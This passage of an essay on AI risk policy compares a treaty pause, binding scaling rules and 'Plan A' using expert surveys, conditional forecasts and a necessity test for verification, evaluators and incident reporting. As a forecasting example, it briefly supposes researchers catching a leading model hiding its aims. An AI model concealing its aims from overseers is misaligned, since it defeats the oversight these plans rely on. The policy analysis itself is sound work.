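Expert surveys can supply the estimates that these comparisons need. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. One bad cyberattack might cost that much, so the figures can't be compared with a 3% bar for engineered pandemics and loss of control.

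To choose between plans, we would need experts' estimates of the risk under each one, and even those could mislead us. Suppose forecasters put the risk at 20% without a treaty and 8% with one. The treaty may not account for the whole 12-point difference, because a world that signs one may already be more careful. If the risk in that world would be 11% without the treaty, the treaty itself lowers the risk by only 3 points. It would be better to ask forecasters for the risk if the treaty passes by a single vote and the risk if it fails by a single vote, since those two worlds should be about equally careful.

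Researchers can also use surveys to look for the reasons behind the estimates. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), prominent AI researchers' estimates range from 99% to effectively zero, and the experts least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned. This might be because learning about AI safety makes people worry, but it might equally be because people who worry choose to learn about it.

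Pairing opponents is a more direct way to find the beliefs that divide them. Each pair looks for a question that events will settle soon, and each person estimates the risk if the answer is yes and if it is no. For example, a pessimist who puts the risk at 20% and an optimist who puts it at 2% might choose the question of whether, by 2028, researchers will catch a leading model hiding its aims.

| | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap |
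|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| If researchers catch one | 24% | 8% | 16 points |
| If they don't | 12% | 1% | 11 points |

Either answer would narrow the gap, but most of it would remain. The pair has found one reason they disagree and should look for others. If every question they try leaves a gap of more than 10 points, they probably disagree about events too far in the future for any near-term evidence to settle.

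Exercises with officials can test whether people would use a plan under pressure, which forecasts handle badly. One group could get the weak version of the earlier clause on automated AI research and another the strong version, then both could face the same ambiguous test result and the same news about a rival. The organisers would record who halted training, how long it took and which exception people used first. Officials are braver when no real company loses money, so a clause that fails in the exercise is more informative than one that works.

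### A procedure

These methods fit together fairly well. Reasoning backwards supplies candidates, the dead-end test removes some, and past cases and scores show what the rest would need. A search could go like this:

1. Fix the risk bar, the period it covers, the date by which a plan must be in force, and the risk without any plan.
2. Drop any plan that couldn't meet the bar even if everyone adopted it and kept to it.
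3. List what each remaining plan needs, and from whom.
4. Find the components that the plans share.
5. Rank those components by what they cost and by how many options they keep open.
6. Write down what evidence would change the ranking, and when to look for it.

Take a bar of 3% by 2040 and a start by the end of 2029. The candidates are a treaty pause, legally binding scaling rules and Plan A. How much a plan has to achieve depends on the risk without it:

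share of the risk to remove = 1 − (bar / risk without a plan)

Someone who thinks the risk is 10% needs a plan that removes 70% of it. At 20% the plan has to remove 85%, and at 50%, 94%. Kokotajlo estimates that Plan A would lower the risk from at least 50% to about 15%, a cut of roughly 70%. The tenfold reduction that Christiano attributes to nearly worldwide rules would remove 90%. MIRI gives no figure for its treaty, but a treaty that lasted until alignment was solved could remove almost all of the risk.

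On these estimates, someone who puts the initial risk at 10% can keep all three candidates, though Plan A only just meets the bar. At 20% they have to drop Plan A, and at 50% only a very durable pause is left. This assumes that a plan removes the same share of the risk whatever the initial risk is, which is surely too simple, but the pattern helps explain why people who are more worried about AI keep returning to the idea of a halt.

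| | Treaty pause | Binding scaling rules | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | The US and China, then the countries that make chips | Congress and the president, then other governments | The US and China, and regulators for a decade |
| What is missing? | Inspection equipment both sides trust | Reliable tests of what a model would try to do | Both of these, and kill switches that work |
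| What is hard to undo? | Years of delayed benefits | More capable models, once trained | Published algorithms and new data centres |
| What would move it up? | A trial inspection finds a training run that the organisers hid | Researchers correctly predict how new models behave in untested situations | Regulators reject deliberately flawed safety cases in a blind trial |

Somebody could run each trial in the last row within a year or two, without a treaty or a new law. It is important to set the pass mark first. If regulators accept 3 of 20 flawed safety cases, for example, supporters of Plan A will call it a good start and critics will call it a disaster, unless they agreed beforehand what would count as good enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly aims to identify triggers for decisions and indicators to watch, rather than predict when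 AGI will arrive.

### Which shared components are really necessary?

Verification, outside evaluators and incident reporting appear in most proposals, which makes them look necessary. We can check by removing each one from each candidate plan and seeing whether the plan still works. We also have to look beyond the three candidates in the table, because other plans are possible.

Without verification, the treaty pause and Plan A both fail, since each government would suspect the other of cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it. Scaling rules in one country don't need foreign inspections, but the regulator still has to know what companies have trained. So verification is necessary in the broad sense that someone other than the developer must be able to find out what it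 has trained. There are two possible exceptions. A company with a long lead could slow down without checking on anyone, but the leads of 2026 are too short for that. A halt would also need very little verification if every government believed that superintelligence would kill its own citizens, because none would want to cheat, but a plan shouldn't rely on every government believing this.

A halt could run for years without outside evaluators. Under a fixed limit on computation, inspectors count chips and operations, and nobody has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators become necessary when training resumes, and scaling rules and Plan A need them from the start. Even then, a government agency with enough technical staff could do the job instead of a nonprofit such as METR.

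Incident reporting is not necessary for any of the three candidate plans. Without it, the treaty would still limit training, regulators could still refuse a bad safety case, and evaluators inside a company would see many incidents for themselves. Reports would improve all three plans by showing what the tests had missed.

A fourth component, the power of somebody other than the developer to refuse permission to train, passes the test more clearly than evaluators or incident reporting. All three plans include it. Without it, scaling rules would be as easy to drop as Anthropic's promise to pause. The plans differ on who should hold this power, so people could agree that it is necessary but not on who should have it.

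A component can be essential to a plan that will probably never happen, so necessity alone doesn't settle what to work on first. In the earlier invented example, a pause had a 5% chance of happening and would cut the risk by 18 points. If it is useless without international verification, having verification ready cuts the expected risk by 0.9 points. A scaling regime had a 50% chance and would cut the risk by 8 points. If it is useless without outside evaluators, having them ready is worth 4 points, and if incident reports make it work a tenth better, they are worth 0.4 points.

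That order could change for two reasons. First, tested inspection equipment might also make a pause more likely. If it raised the chance from 5% to 15%, verification would be worth 2.7 points instead of 0.9. Second, some measures might cost much less than others. If incident reporting cost a twentieth as much as placing evaluators in every frontier company, it would remove twice as much risk for the same money, so it would make sense to start with it even though none of the three plans depends on it.
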